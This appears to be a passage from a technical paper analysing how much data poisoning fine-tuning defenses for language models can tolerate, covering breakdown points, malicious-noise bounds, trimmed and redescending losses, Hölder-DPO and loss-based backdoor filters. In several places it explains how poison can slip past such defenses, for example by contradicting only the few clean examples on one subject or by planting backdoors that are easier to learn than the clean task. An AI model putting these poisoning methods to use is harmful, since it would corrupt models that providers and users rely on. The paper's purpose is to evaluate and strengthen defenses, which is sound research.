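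A provider could accept the customer's file and return the original model untrained. If that model is safe, poison cannot cause a safety breakdown, even at ε = 1. But the model has not learned the customer's task, so it falls short of u even when the file is clean. The utility breakdown point is therefore 0, and so is the overall breakdown point. This result holds only if the defender sets u above the original model's score on the task. The defender should also set u no higher than the score after fine-tuning on clean data, or every defense would fail even without poison.

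Filtering out nearly all of the fine-tuning data is almost the same as not fine-tuning. Stricter filtering can therefore raise the safety breakdown point while lowering the utility breakdown point, and a paper that reports only harmful scores will not show this tradeoff.

τ needs similar care. If fine-tuning on clean data alone pushes harm above τ, as it can when benign examples weaken refusals, the safety breakdown point is 0 and the adversary has nothing left to do.

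The main drawback of this definition is that the breakdown point depends on the thresholds. Davies and Gather warn that replacing infinity with some large number would lose the simplicity of the original. In the results of Hu and colleagues, the undefended model has a harmful score of 21.9 at 5% poison, so its safety breakdown point is at most 5% if τ is 20%. The same results give an upper limit of only 10% if τ is 30%, and 20% if τ is 50%. These are upper limits because a different choice of poison might have done the same damage with fewer examples.

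The breakdown point also depends on the clean data and the contamination model, even for simple estimators. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) considers the median absolute deviation, which measures spread by the median distance of the values from their median. This estimator breaks down if it falls to zero or goes to infinity. If a sample has eleven different values, the adversary must replace five to break it. If five of the eleven are already 1.3, changing one more to 1.3 is enough, because most of the values are then identical and the estimate falls to zero. For continuous distributions, the same estimator has a breakdown point of 1/4 under one common distance between distributions and 1/2 under another.

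A breakdown point for a language model therefore needs to come with its thresholds, its contamination model and a description of the clean data.

### What a single fraction assumes

A single figure such as "this defense tolerates 5% poison" applies to datasets of other sizes only if tolerance scales with n, so that if 50 poisoned examples in 1,000 are safe, 50,000 in a million are too. This holds for the median, since breaking it always takes about half the sample. But one false value is enough to break the mean at any size, so its breakdown point shrinks to zero as n grows. Backdoors may behave like the mean, given the near-constant counts of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found. If 250 examples were always enough, the breakdown point would be 25% for a set of 1,000 and 0.025% for a set of a million.

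Describing breakdown with a single fraction also implies that every smaller fraction is safe and every larger one is dangerous, which assumes that damage does not fall as ε rises. This assumption holds by construction for a fixed defense and the worst possible poison, because an adversary who may alter up to 100 examples can choose to alter only 50.

The assumption can fail when the defense uses ε as a setting. Suppose the statistician with the combined estimator switched to the crude median at 0.2 instead of 0.1. The estimator would break down for ε between 0.1 and 0.2, then work again from 0.2 up to one half. A filter that discards more of the file when its operator expects more poison could behave the same way.

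In experiments that test one recipe for poison at a few values of ε, as most do, damage does not necessarily increase with the poisoned fraction. A recipe that relies on contrast with clean examples may do more damage when the set contains more clean examples. A researcher who finds no harm at 10% poison therefore cannot assume that the same recipe is harmless at 5%.

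## Why half the data is the usual limit, and what moves it

The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible for any estimate of location that shifts with the data. This limit depends on several assumptions about the defender and the clean data. When one of them fails, the limit can fall below 5% or rise above 99%.

### Two halves that look alike

Take six clean numbers, x₁ to x₆, and any equivariant rule T, so that adding λ to every value adds λ to the estimate. An adversary who may replace three of the numbers could add λ to the last three or subtract λ from the first three:

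y = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ + λ, x₅ + λ, x₆ + λ)

z = (x₁ − λ, x₂ − λ, x₃ − λ, x₄, x₅, x₆)

Adding λ to every number in z produces y, so T(y) = T(z) + λ. Since the two estimates are λ apart, at least one is λ/2 or more from the estimate on the clean data. The adversary can make λ as large as it likes, so replacing half the numbers breaks the rule. Davies and Gather prove the same limit for a broad class of problems with this kind of symmetry.

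They illustrate it with the sample 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 + λ, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ. Either cluster could be the clean one, and an equivariant rule has no basis for choosing. The same can happen in fine-tuning. Suppose half of the examples in a customer-service file give a refund period of 30 days and the other half give 60. If the two halves are otherwise alike, no weights computed from the file alone can favor the true period.

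The argument assumes that the defender has no prior idea of the answer. Davies and Gather point out that knowing the answer's range is enough to reach a breakdown point of 1. A provider that wants its model to refuse harmful requests knows something more useful. It can prefer refusals to harmful answers even when refusals are the minority, although this doesn't help with the refund period.

The limit of one half also assumes that the poison can copy the shape of the clean data exactly. If one value in the sample is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, an equivariant rule that tells the clusters apart is easy to define, although the median still fails. In a more realistic case, a few data points lie very close to a straight line among random noise, and a rule may find them even if 99% of the data is noise. Random noise does not imitate the signal, but an adversary who knew about the line could add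 a second one.

The proof also requires the rule to return a single answer and to use only the untrusted data. It requires every clean number to be equally informative about the answer, which is rarely true of the examples in a fine-tuning set.

### Classification and the examples that matter

Random errors in yes-or-no labels have the same limit of one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the standard model, in which each label flips independently with a probability below one half. The correct label then stays in the majority on average, whereas at exactly one half the labels carry no information about the correct ones.

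Malicious errors do far more damage. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a learner that requests examples one at a time. With probability ε, an adversary who knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state supplies the example instead. For almost any set of candidate rules, a learner can guarantee an error below α on every distribution only if

ε < α / (1 + α)

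An error of 5% therefore requires less than 4.8% poison.

The proof uses two rules that agree on every input except two rare ones, u and w. Rule 1 labels u positive and w negative, and rule 2 does the reverse. Under either rule, a fraction α of clean positive examples have the rare input that the rule labels positive, and the rest have a common input that both rules label positive. Negative examples follow the same pattern.

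The adversary presents the rare inputs with the wrong labels. If rule 1 is correct, the learner sees u among the positive examples with probability (1 − ε)α and w with probability ε. If rule 2 is correct, these two probabilities swap. They are equal when ε = (1 − ε)α, or ε = α/(1 + α). The learner then sees the same distribution of data under both rules, so more data cannot help it tell them apart. However it classifies u and w, it is wrong under one of the rules on an input that makes up a fraction α of the positive or negative examples.

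This limit is much tighter than one half because the adversary has to match only the clean examples that bear on the disputed question. Suppose a file has 1,000 clean examples, 50 of which cover one subject, and an adversary adds 50 that contradict them. The file is 4.8% poisoned, but half of the examples on that subject are false. If a share s of the clean examples bear on a question, the adversary can match them with a contamination fraction of s/(1 + s):

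| Share of clean examples that bear on the question | Contamination needed to match them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% |

The share of clean examples on a given subject can also be zero. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the clean examples came from a sentiment task and taught the model nothing about refusing harmful requests. Every fine-tuning example on that subject was therefore poison, even when poison made up only 5% of the set. The model's tendency to refuse came from its earlier training, so the clean majority did not protect it.

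Reweighting cannot raise Kearns and Li's limit. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples already achieves the best possible worst-case error, ε/(1 − ε), among learners that return a fixed rule. That method weights every example equally. The guarantee assumes a set of rules too simple to fit arbitrary labels, whereas a large language model can fit them, and reweighting may still help against poison weaker than the worst case.

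Blanc proves that a learner can halve this error if it may answer at random. When the candidate rules disagree on an input, the learner can toss a coin and be wrong only half the time, whichever rule is correct. With 10% malicious errors, the best guaranteed error falls from 11.1% to 5.6%. Under strong contamination, where the adversary sees the data first, it falls from 20% to 15%, or to 10% if the learner also has enough inputs that the adversary has not touched, even unlabeled ones. Language models sample their answers too, but a model that gives a harmful answer half the time is not safe, because a user can ask again.

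Learners that see only positive examples tolerate even less contamination. Kearns and Li show that for rules requiring several conditions to hold at once, each on one of n yes-or-no features, the limit is below α/(n − 1), or 0.05% for a 5% error with 101 features. Their proof uses many candidate rules, each of which rejects a different input. The adversary supplies the input that the correct rule rejects as often as each accepted input appears, so all of them look equally acceptable. Supervised fine-tuning resembles this setting in that it shows the model completions to imitate and none to avoid.

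### Lists of answers and trusted examples

A defender can sometimes tolerate poisoning of more than half the data by returning several answers. In list-decodable learning, an idea from 2008, an algorithm succeeds if at least one answer on a short list is accurate. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) show in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that this is often possible even when most of the data is poisoned. If half of the data is clean, the list may need two entries, one for the clean cluster and one for the false one. If a tenth is clean, the adversary can build nine false clusters, and the list may need ten entries.

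Poison that resembles the clean data can shift the answer only slightly, and poison that differs a lot forms a cluster of its own. Charikar and colleagues apply this to estimating the mean of a distribution whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. One entry on the list is within about

σ / √(1 − ε)

of the true mean, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. The clean share, 1 − ε, appears under the square root, so the error is about 2σ when a quarter of the data is clean and 10σ when 1% is. The bound does not grow with the number of dimensions d, but it requires at least d/(1 − ε) examples. A file of 1,000 examples, a quarter of them clean, meets that condition only up to 250 dimensions, and language models have billions of parameters.

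A list of candidate models is of little use to a provider who must release only one. In semi-verified learning, which Charikar and colleagues introduced, the defender also has a small set of trusted examples drawn from the same distribution as the clean data. The defender uses the untrusted data to make a list of k candidates and the trusted examples to choose among them.

Picking the right candidate from a list of k takes only about log k trusted examples. Suppose each example has an even chance of ruling out any given wrong candidate. Of 1,000 wrong candidates, about one remains on average after 10 examples, and after 17 the chance that any remain is below 1%. Doubling the list adds one more example. In practice, an example usually counts against a candidate without ruling it out, so more are needed, but the number still grows with the logarithm of k.

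A defender with no trusted examples can still use a method that needs them, by drawing small groups at random from the untrusted data and treating each group in turn as if it were trusted. Each group produces one answer. If 10% of the data is clean and the method needs three trusted examples, about one group in 1,000 is entirely clean, so a list of several thousand answers will almost certainly include one based on clean examples.

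Trusted examples can select the best entry on a list, but they do not make the entries more accurate. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) observes that the error in typical semi-verified results depends on the share of clean data and does not shrink with more trusted examples. This is partly because earlier methods look for a cluster that overlaps with the clean data, and the overlap may contain only an unrepresentative part of that data.

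Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, remove this limit for Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, at the cost of a longer list. To get one entry within a distance r of the true mean, the list needs about

exp( ln²(1/(1 − ε)) / r² )

entries, with an unknown constant in the exponent. They prove that this is the best possible size up to that constant, and it does not depend on the dimension. Suppose a quarter of the data is clean and the constant is 1. An error of 0.5 takes about 2,200 entries, and an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁸³.

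Choosing from these lists takes far fewer trusted examples than entries, roughly 30 and 19,000 respectively. Averaging trusted examples alone would take about d/r² of them, which is millions or more when d is in the millions. In principle, heavily poisoned data can therefore replace most of the trusted examples in a high-dimensional problem. But the efficient version of the method needs more untrusted examples than the exponential of the list's length, so it is impractical for defending fine-tuning.

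The highest tolerance comes from a problem with more structure. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers a large set of yes-or-no items and reviewers who each judge r randomly chosen items. If the honest reviewers make no mistakes, a defender can recover nearly all the correct answers as long as more than 1 in 2^r reviewers is honest. When each reviewer judges ten items, that threshold is 1 in 1,024, so more than 99.9% of the reviewers can be malicious.

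There are 2^r patterns of answers to any r items. If the honest share is above 1/2^r, the correct pattern must appear more often than that, so at least one other pattern appears less often and the defender can rule it out. Combining these exclusions across all groups of r items leaves only a few possible solutions, and a fixed number of trusted answers is enough to identify the right one. At exactly 1/2^r, malicious reviewers can make every pattern equally common, so the data contains no information about which is correct. The method needs more than n^r reviewers for n items, or over 10²⁰ when n is 100 and r is 10.

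These results depend on trusted examples about the disputed question. A provider could use its collection of safe refusals to identify which version of a model refuses harmful requests, but not to identify the correct refund period. The practical defenses that learn weights from a trusted set have the same limitation.

### Diverse clean data

Diversity among honest contributions lowers the limit because poison can pass for an unusual one. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) measure this effect for n machines that each compute a gradient on their own data. A server combines the gradients without knowing which f of the machines are malicious.

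They describe diversity with two numbers, G and B. The average squared distance between an honest machine's gradient and the honest average may be at most

G² + B² × (length of the honest average)²

G allows a fixed amount of disagreement, and B allows disagreement that grows as the average gradient grows. No algorithm can guarantee a finite error once the malicious share f/n reaches

1 / (2 + B²)

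The limit is one half when B = 0, a third when B = 1 and a sixth when B = 2. Even when the malicious share is below the limit, G causes an unavoidable error, which increases sharply as the share approaches the limit.

In the proof, f machines pull the model strongly toward a distant point, another f pull it strongly toward zero, and the rest pull it weakly toward zero. Either strong group could be the malicious one. The adversary needs to match only the honest machines that pull strongly, just as Kearns and Li's adversary needs to match only the examples on a disputed input.

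The two limits have the same formula. Suppose a share s of the honest machines have the gradient g and the rest have a gradient of zero. The average gradient of the honest machines is then sg, and the average squared distance from it is s(1 − s) times the squared length of g. With G = 0, the condition on diversity becomes s(1 − s) ≤ B²s², so s can be as small as 1/(1 + B²). Substituting that into s/(1 + s) gives 1/(2 + B²).

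Allouah and colleagues also tested this on images of handwritten digits. Ten honest machines each held images of only one digit, and between one and nine malicious machines sent gradients with the sign reversed. Four robust ways of combining the gradients all failed once more than a quarter of the machines were malicious. The classical limit of one half had not explained such early failures.

Individual fine-tuning examples probably differ from one another more than these machines do, because each example covers only one request. If each example counts as a machine, B can be very large. A defense that treats unusual gradients as poison could then remove the only clean examples on a rare subject.

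### The "impossible safety" argument

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that highly accurate large models are impossible to secure because their training data is so diverse. The data is unverified and comes from many users who write very differently, and the models memorize it using an enormous number of parameters. Training repeatedly averages vectors computed from this data, so secure training should be at least as hard as securely estimating a mean.

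They then show that estimating this mean accurately is impossible in the worst case. Let f of N users be malicious, and let every user's vector have a length of at most Δ. Suppose N − f users submit −Δu and f users submit Δu, where u is a vector of length 1. If the smaller group is malicious, the honest mean is −Δu. But the malicious users could equally be f members of the larger group, in which case the smaller group is honest and the honest mean is closer to Δu by 2fΔ/(N − f). The data is identical in both cases, so every estimator has an error of at least

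fΔ / (N − f) = Δ ε/(1 − ε)

in one of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that Δ grows like the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 10¹² parameters, Δ is then about a million, and one malicious user in a thousand can cause an error of about 1,000. They report this as a squared distance of 10⁶.

The argument applies even to strong defenses, and the attack it describes is simple. Malicious users submit exactly what an honest minority might submit, so no detector can find them, and every positive ε causes some error. Earlier work that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite shows that, for certain linear and logistic regression problems, attackers who can only contribute data can do as much harm as attackers who can send any gradient they like.

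El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider their own threat model too optimistic because honest users also write hateful or false text, and because generative AI makes fake accounts so cheap to create that malicious users may not remain a minority.

The proof is correct, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion about large models. No algorithm can solve every learning problem, because it would also have to solve mean estimation. But a fine-tuning defense has to solve only its own problem, which requires keeping harm below a threshold rather than recovering the honest mean exactly.

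Dimension also matters less than it might seem from an error of 1,000. That error is only 0.1% of Δ, and the proof reaches it by assuming that one honest user in a thousand could have a vector of length one million pointing in one shared direction. A more typical vector of that length spreads across all 10¹² dimensions and has a component of about 1 in any given direction, which reduces the error from the same construction to about 0.001. The assumption about Δ could still hold for some text, since gradient lengths in language data follow a power law and a few are extremely large. A defender who clipped every example's gradient to a length c would limit Δ to c whatever the dimension, though clipping would also change what the model learns from clean examples.

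Some of the cost of high dimension comes from the defense and not from the problem itself. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study a set of related tasks, each with n examples, where an adversary controls a fraction ε of the tasks. Several popular methods have a worst-case contamination error of about

ε√(d/n)

while the proved lower bound is only

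ε/√n

With 10% contamination, 100 examples per task and 10,000 dimensions, these are 1 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Some of the weaker methods pull all tasks toward a shared center, and others give each task an outlier score.

The gap arises because random error puts a clean task's average about √(d/n) from its true mean, so a poisoned task can sit at the same distance without looking unusual. The clean tasks' errors largely cancel because they point in unrelated directions, but an adversary can point all of its errors the same way. Tian and colleagues avoid the extra factor of √d with a filtering method that combines gradients across tasks and nearly matches the lower bound over a broad range of cases. Their guarantees assume that each loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum, which is not generally true of a language model. Differences between the clean tasks also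 add an error that more tasks cannot remove.

How well the premise of diverse users fits a fine-tuning set depends on who wrote it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that training can be secure when most users are honest and each provides plenty of data from the same distribution. A file written for one narrow task under one set of instructions comes fairly close to those conditions, but a collection of prompts from thousands of users does not. Even the narrow file may have few or no clean examples about harmful requests, so an honest majority protects the task much better than it protects the model's refusals.

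### Generating text instead of estimating a value

Theorists have studied how much contamination language generation can tolerate. In a model that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, an adversary picks a target language, meaning a set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it outputs only new strings that belong to the target, even if it never identifies which language the target is.

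*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary insert false strings and omit true ones. It proves that generation is possible for every countable collection of languages if and only if the contaminated fraction tends to zero. There can be infinitely many false strings as long as they become rare enough, but no constant fraction, however small, is safe for every collection.

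To see why, suppose all strings are divided into 20 infinite groups, and each of 20 languages contains every string except those in a different one of the groups. The adversary draws equally from all the groups, so 5% of the data is false whichever language is the target. Every string the generator could output is wrong for one of the 20 languages, and the generator cannot tell from the data which language is the target. With 1,000 groups and 1,000 languages, the same construction works with 0.1% contamination.

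The same dependence on the number of languages appears when the adversary may insert at most k false strings. As *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) explains, the generator can then safely use strings that belong to every language consistent with the data after allowing for k errors. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) gives lower bounds on the number of examples this requires, which include a term of 2k for some pairs of languages and k times the number of languages for some larger collections. The k false strings make up half of 2k examples but only 5% of 20k, the term for such a collection of 20 languages, so having more candidate languages lowers the tolerable fraction.

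Generation is more fragile when the output must be varied. Mehrotra and colleagues also study dense generation, in which the output must cover a substantial part of the target language. For some collections, infinitely many false strings can cause the generator to fail, however rare they are. But if the data is ordered so that difficult strings cannot appear much too early, they show that dense generation is possible for every countable collection as long as the contaminated fraction tends to zero. Ordinary generation has the same condition on the contaminated fraction.

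These thresholds are stricter than fine-tuning needs in one way, because the generator must eventually stop making errors altogether, while a provider may accept a low harmful score. They are more lenient in another, because the generator in this model has unlimited time and data, so a fixed number of false strings never prevents success. A fine-tuning run ends after a set number of steps, so the finding by Souly and colleagues that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned examples does not contradict the theory.

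## Weights based on an example's loss

Loss-based defenses drop or down-weight the examples with the highest losses, on the assumption that a model fits poisoned examples badly. This worked moderately well for Wan and colleagues. When they retrained their model without the highest-loss examples, which included half of the poison, the backdoor's success rate on triggered inputs fell from 92.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 3.0%.

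### Fit, drop, refit

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, repeat this kind of filtering several times. Their goal is the trimmed loss estimator, which chooses the parameters θ together with a set S containing a fixed share q of the n examples:

minimize Σ ℓ_i(θ) over i in S, for all θ and all S of size qn

Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, even for linear regression, so the method alternates between two easier steps, fitting the model and selecting examples. It first fits the model to all the data, then keeps the share q of examples with the lowest losses and refits on those. It then scores the whole set again and repeats, so an example dropped in one round can return in the next.

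Suppose a dataset has ten examples with inputs x = 1, 2, …, 10 and outputs y = 2x, and an adversary changes the outputs at x = 1, 2 and 3 to 100. A defender fits the model y = θx by least squares and drops the three examples with the largest loss in each round. The first fit has a slope of 3.49. It misses the false outputs by at least 89 and the clean ones by at most 15, so the defender drops the three false examples, and the refitted slope is 2.

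If the adversary also changes the output at x = 4 to 100, one false example remains after every round, and the slope settles at 2.99. It settles at 12.7 if the false outputs are 1,000, and at 1,080 if they are 100,000. Trimming 30% therefore doesn't protect against a contamination fraction of 40%, because the adversary can make the slope arbitrarily large.

Shen and Sanghavi prove that, for linear models, each round of the procedure at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error due to ordinary noise that more data does not remove. The proof assumes that the adversary corrupts only outputs, that q is below the clean share, and that the clean share exceeds an unspecified constant. The exact trimmed estimator can reach a breakdown point of one half in linear regression, but this theorem does not show that the practical procedure does.

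Their experiments on image classifiers go beyond the theorem. When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, were systematically wrong, trimming raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, compared with 90% for training on only the clean examples. When 70% of the labels were wrong at random, trimming raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. Trimming can still help when more than half the labels are randomly wrong because the errors are spread over nine wrong classes, about 8% each, while 30% of the labels are still correct. If an adversary concentrated the errors on one wrong class, the wrong labels would outnumber the correct ones.

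In each case they set q five percentage points below the true clean share, which a defender would not normally know. Trimming too much can also lower accuracy. On handwritten digits with 70% random errors, keeping 15 points less than the clean share gave 68% accuracy, compared with 81% with no defense.

### One extreme input

The theorem would fail without its restriction to corrupted outputs. If the last of the ten clean examples, at x = 10, is replaced with a false example at x = 100 and y = −100, least squares gives a slope of −0.92. The false example misses this line by only 8, while the clean examples at x = 7, 8 and 9 miss it by 20 to 26. The defender drops those three, and the refitted slope is −0.97. Further rounds drop the same three clean examples. The rule fails with only one false example in ten, even though it trims three, because the false example's extreme input pulls the first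 fit close to it.

The exact trimmed estimator would have found the correct slope of 2, where seven clean examples have a loss of zero. The alternating procedure never reaches that slope from this starting point.

A gentler alternative to trimming is a loss that grows more slowly than the square of the residual r, the gap between an output and its prediction. Two examples are the absolute loss |r| and Huber's loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear beyond. Both are convex (bowl-shaped), so in linear regression training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Both limit the effect of a false output, but an example's effect on the slope is also proportional to its input x, which has no limit. Under the absolute loss, the fitted slope is the median of the ratios y/x, weighted by the size of x. The nine clean examples have a total weight of 45 and the false one has 100, so the fitted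 slope is −1. The adversary could have produced any other slope in the same way.

Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, note that convex losses of this type have a breakdown point of zero in regression when inputs can be extreme. In a neural network, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters takes the place of the input x, so an example with a very large gradient can have the same leverage as an extreme input.

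Redescending losses reduce the pull of an example back to zero as its residual grows. One such loss weights each residual by

w = exp(−βr²/(2σ²))

where σ is the typical size of clean errors and β sets how strict the weighting is. With β = 0.5, an example one σ from its prediction has a weight of 0.78, one at 3σ has 0.11, and one at 10σ has about 10⁻¹¹. At the correct slope of 2, the false example in the regression has a residual of −300 and essentially no effect.

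However, the loss is no longer convex. With σ = 1, it has another local minimum at a slope close to −1, where the model fits the false example almost perfectly and the clean examples have little weight. Training that starts near that slope will stay there. A redescending loss can keep distant poison from affecting the model only if the model starts closer to the clean data than to the poison.

The ordinary loss for language models offers no such protection. Minimizing negative log-probability amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. In *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models*, Li and Vidyashankar (2025) study this divergence for mixture models, which describe data as coming from several hidden groups. A single observation to which the model assigns almost no probability can have unlimited influence and can determine the fit. They prove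 a positive lower bound on the breakdown point for divergences that cap this influence.

### A 50% breakdown point for neural networks

Ghosh and Jana train neural networks that predict a single number by minimizing the β-divergence, which produces the weights w above when the clean errors follow a bell curve. For a fixed σ, training then amounts to maximizing the average of

exp(−β(y_i − μ(x_i, θ))²/(2σ²))

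where μ(x_i, θ) is the network's prediction. No example can contribute more than 1 or less than 0 to this average. The method also estimates σ, alternating between updates to σ and to the network.

The adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the outputs at each input and leaves the inputs unchanged. Breakdown occurs when the estimated σ or a prediction at some training input goes to infinity. The breakdown point is provably one half for 0 < β ≤ 1 and zero for β = 0, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

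The theorem makes two assumptions about the sequence of contaminating distributions, indexed by m. First, the share of the poison inside any bounded range of outputs must shrink to zero as m grows. For example, the distributions could spread the false outputs evenly between m and m + 1, so that all of them eventually exceed any fixed value. The second, milder assumption limits how sharply the poison can concentrate at single points.

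This assumption excludes most of what a careful adversary would do. Poison that stays five σ from the clean outputs remains in a bounded range, so the theorem does not limit the damage it causes. Ghosh and Jana say the condition covers almost all practically relevant diverging contamination. That may be reasonable for faulty sensors, but an adversary who expects robust training has no reason to send their examples toward infinity.

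The theorem also concerns the best possible fit to the contaminated distribution, but Ghosh and Jana prove only that their algorithm approaches stationary points, where the gradient is zero. These may include poor local minima like the one in the small regression. Their simulations use networks with 16 to 10,351 parameters and contamination fractions of up to 30%.

### Hölder-DPO and flipped preferences

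Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply the same family of divergences to preference data. Let p_i be the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference in pair i, calculated from how far training has shifted the two responses' probabilities relative to a reference model. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the average of −log p_i. Their method, Hölder-DPO, minimizes

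−((1 + γ)/N) Σ p_i^γ + (γ/N) Σ p_i^(1+γ)

where N is the number of pairs and γ, set to 2 by default, controls how strongly the loss discounts pairs that the model disagrees with.

Differentiating both losses shows the difference. DPO multiplies a pair's gradient by 1 − p, so the pairs that the model disagrees with most have the most weight. Hölder-DPO multiplies it by γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)², which is 6p²(1 − p)² at the default setting:

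| Model's probability for the recorded preference | DPO weight | Hölder-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0006 |

At γ = 2, a pair that strongly contradicts the model has as little weight as one the model has already learned. Training starts from the reference model, where every p is 0.5, so all pairs begin with equal weight. The early steps determine which pairs later contradict the model.

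The contamination model is Huber's mixture restricted to flipped labels, with ε below one half. Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that the correct model would give flipped pairs a probability close to zero. That assumption is plausible when one response is clearly better, but not when reasonable people would disagree.

Hölder-DPO is provably redescending, meaning that the effect of a small amount of label flipping tends to zero as the model's implied reward for the wrongly rejected response grows. DPO and four of its variants provably lack this property. The analysis uses the influence function, which measures how fast the solution changes as the contamination fraction ε rises from zero, so it describes very small contamination and does not establish a breakdown point.

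The evidence for larger fractions is experimental. Fujisawa and colleagues randomly flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 pairs of film-review continuations and trained GPT2-large on the result. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every level. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's preferred responses 63% of the time after training with Hölder-DPO and 58% of the time after DPO.

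The method can also estimate ε and flag the pairs with the lowest p as flipped. At 40% flips in the film-review experiment, the estimate was 23.7% with the default setting, and 93% of the flagged pairs were flipped. Removing the flagged pairs would leave an effective contamination of about 24%. With γ = 6, the estimate was 41.2% and the precision was 83%, so removal would leave about 10%. However, a defender without clean data would not know to choose that setting.

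On Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, Hölder-DPO estimated that 25% of the data was contaminated, even though no labels had been artificially flipped. Plain DPO trained on the filtered data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. The removed pairs often involved requests that a model should refuse, but both responses gave information anyway. A provider who filters for general quality could therefore lose many safety-relevant examples.

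Random flips leave a correct majority on almost every subject. If an adversary flips every pair about one subject, nothing in the data contradicts those labels. The model starts at p = 0.5 on these pairs and learns the false preference, after which the flipped pairs are weighted like clean pairs that the model fits well.

### Poison that is easy to learn

All these methods fail if poison has a lower loss than clean data. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found this for image classifiers in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks, and for all nine the average loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned examples was close to zero after two passes through the training data. A trigger that always appears with the same label is a simpler pattern than the appearance of a cat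 or a truck, so the network learns it first.

Shen and Sanghavi had reported the opposite. Their procedure cut a backdoor's success rate from above 96% to about 1% or less by discarding the 2% of examples with the highest loss, provided that they stopped the early rounds of training before the network fitted everything. Li and colleagues point out that this earlier work tested only BadNets attacks, which are simple and stamp a fixed mark on an image. *BackdoorBench* (2024) supports that explanation: in most of its tests the loss of poisoned examples fell faster than that of clean ones, and more so with more or stronger poison, but BadNets was an exception.

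When poisoned examples have the lowest losses, trimming high-loss examples increases effective contamination. If a set contains 10% poison and the defender discards the 20% with the highest loss, all of it clean, effective contamination rises to 12.5%. The discarded examples are also likely to be unusual. Suppose 50 clean examples cover a rare subject and trimming removes 40 of them. The adversary then needs only 10 surviving poisoned examples to match the number of clean examples on that subject.

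Reversing the rule and discarding low-loss examples is not enough either. Li and colleagues found that some poisoned examples still have high losses, and that leaving 50 or 100 of them in the set can be enough for a powerful attack. After about 20 passes through the data, many clean examples have low losses too. Their defense therefore isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss early in training, then trains the model to get those wrong while it learns the rest, which in effect gives the isolated examples negative weights. They report that this worked even when 50% of the data was poisoned.

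In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) strengthen the low-loss signal before using it. They train a model on the half of the data with the lowest loss, make it unlearn the other half, and score all the data again. After about ten rounds, the model has learned little except the backdoor, so the examples it fits well are mostly poison. A further step recovers clean examples wrongly grouped with the poison. The attack success rate stayed below 2% in all their main tests, most of which used 10% poison.

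The evidence on language models is mixed. Wan and colleagues found that their models learned the poison later than the clean data. After two of the ten passes, the backdoor worked on only 21.4% of triggered inputs, while ordinary accuracy was already within 4.5% of its final value. But they chose poisoned texts that clearly contradicted their labels, which favors a high-loss filter. By contrast, *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) bases its filter on the finding that language models learn a backdoor faster than the clean task. That finding comes from analyzing learning by frequency, which separates slowly varying patterns from rapidly varying ones.

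The amount of poison may explain part of the disagreement. About 2% of the examples in Wan and colleagues' experiment were poisoned, compared with 10% in most of the image experiments, and backdoors are easier to learn from more examples. If so, a filter that removes high-loss examples could catch a weak attack but keep the poison in a stronger one. A defender who does not know the attack cannot tell from the losses alone whether to discard the high-loss or the low-loss examples. Low loss is also poor evidence of what an example teaches in combination with others, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Homeopathic Learning* that judging examples in isolation can underestimate a dataset's effect.

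### Filtering before the learner is known

A company that publishes or sells a dataset may want to filter it once for all customers, without knowing which models those customers will train. *LARP* (Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov, 2025) calls this learner-agnostic prefiltering and judges a filter by the worst result among a specified set of learners. It constructs a case in which some filter gives the best learner a squared error of order ε², but every filter leaves the worst learner with an error that does not shrink with ε.

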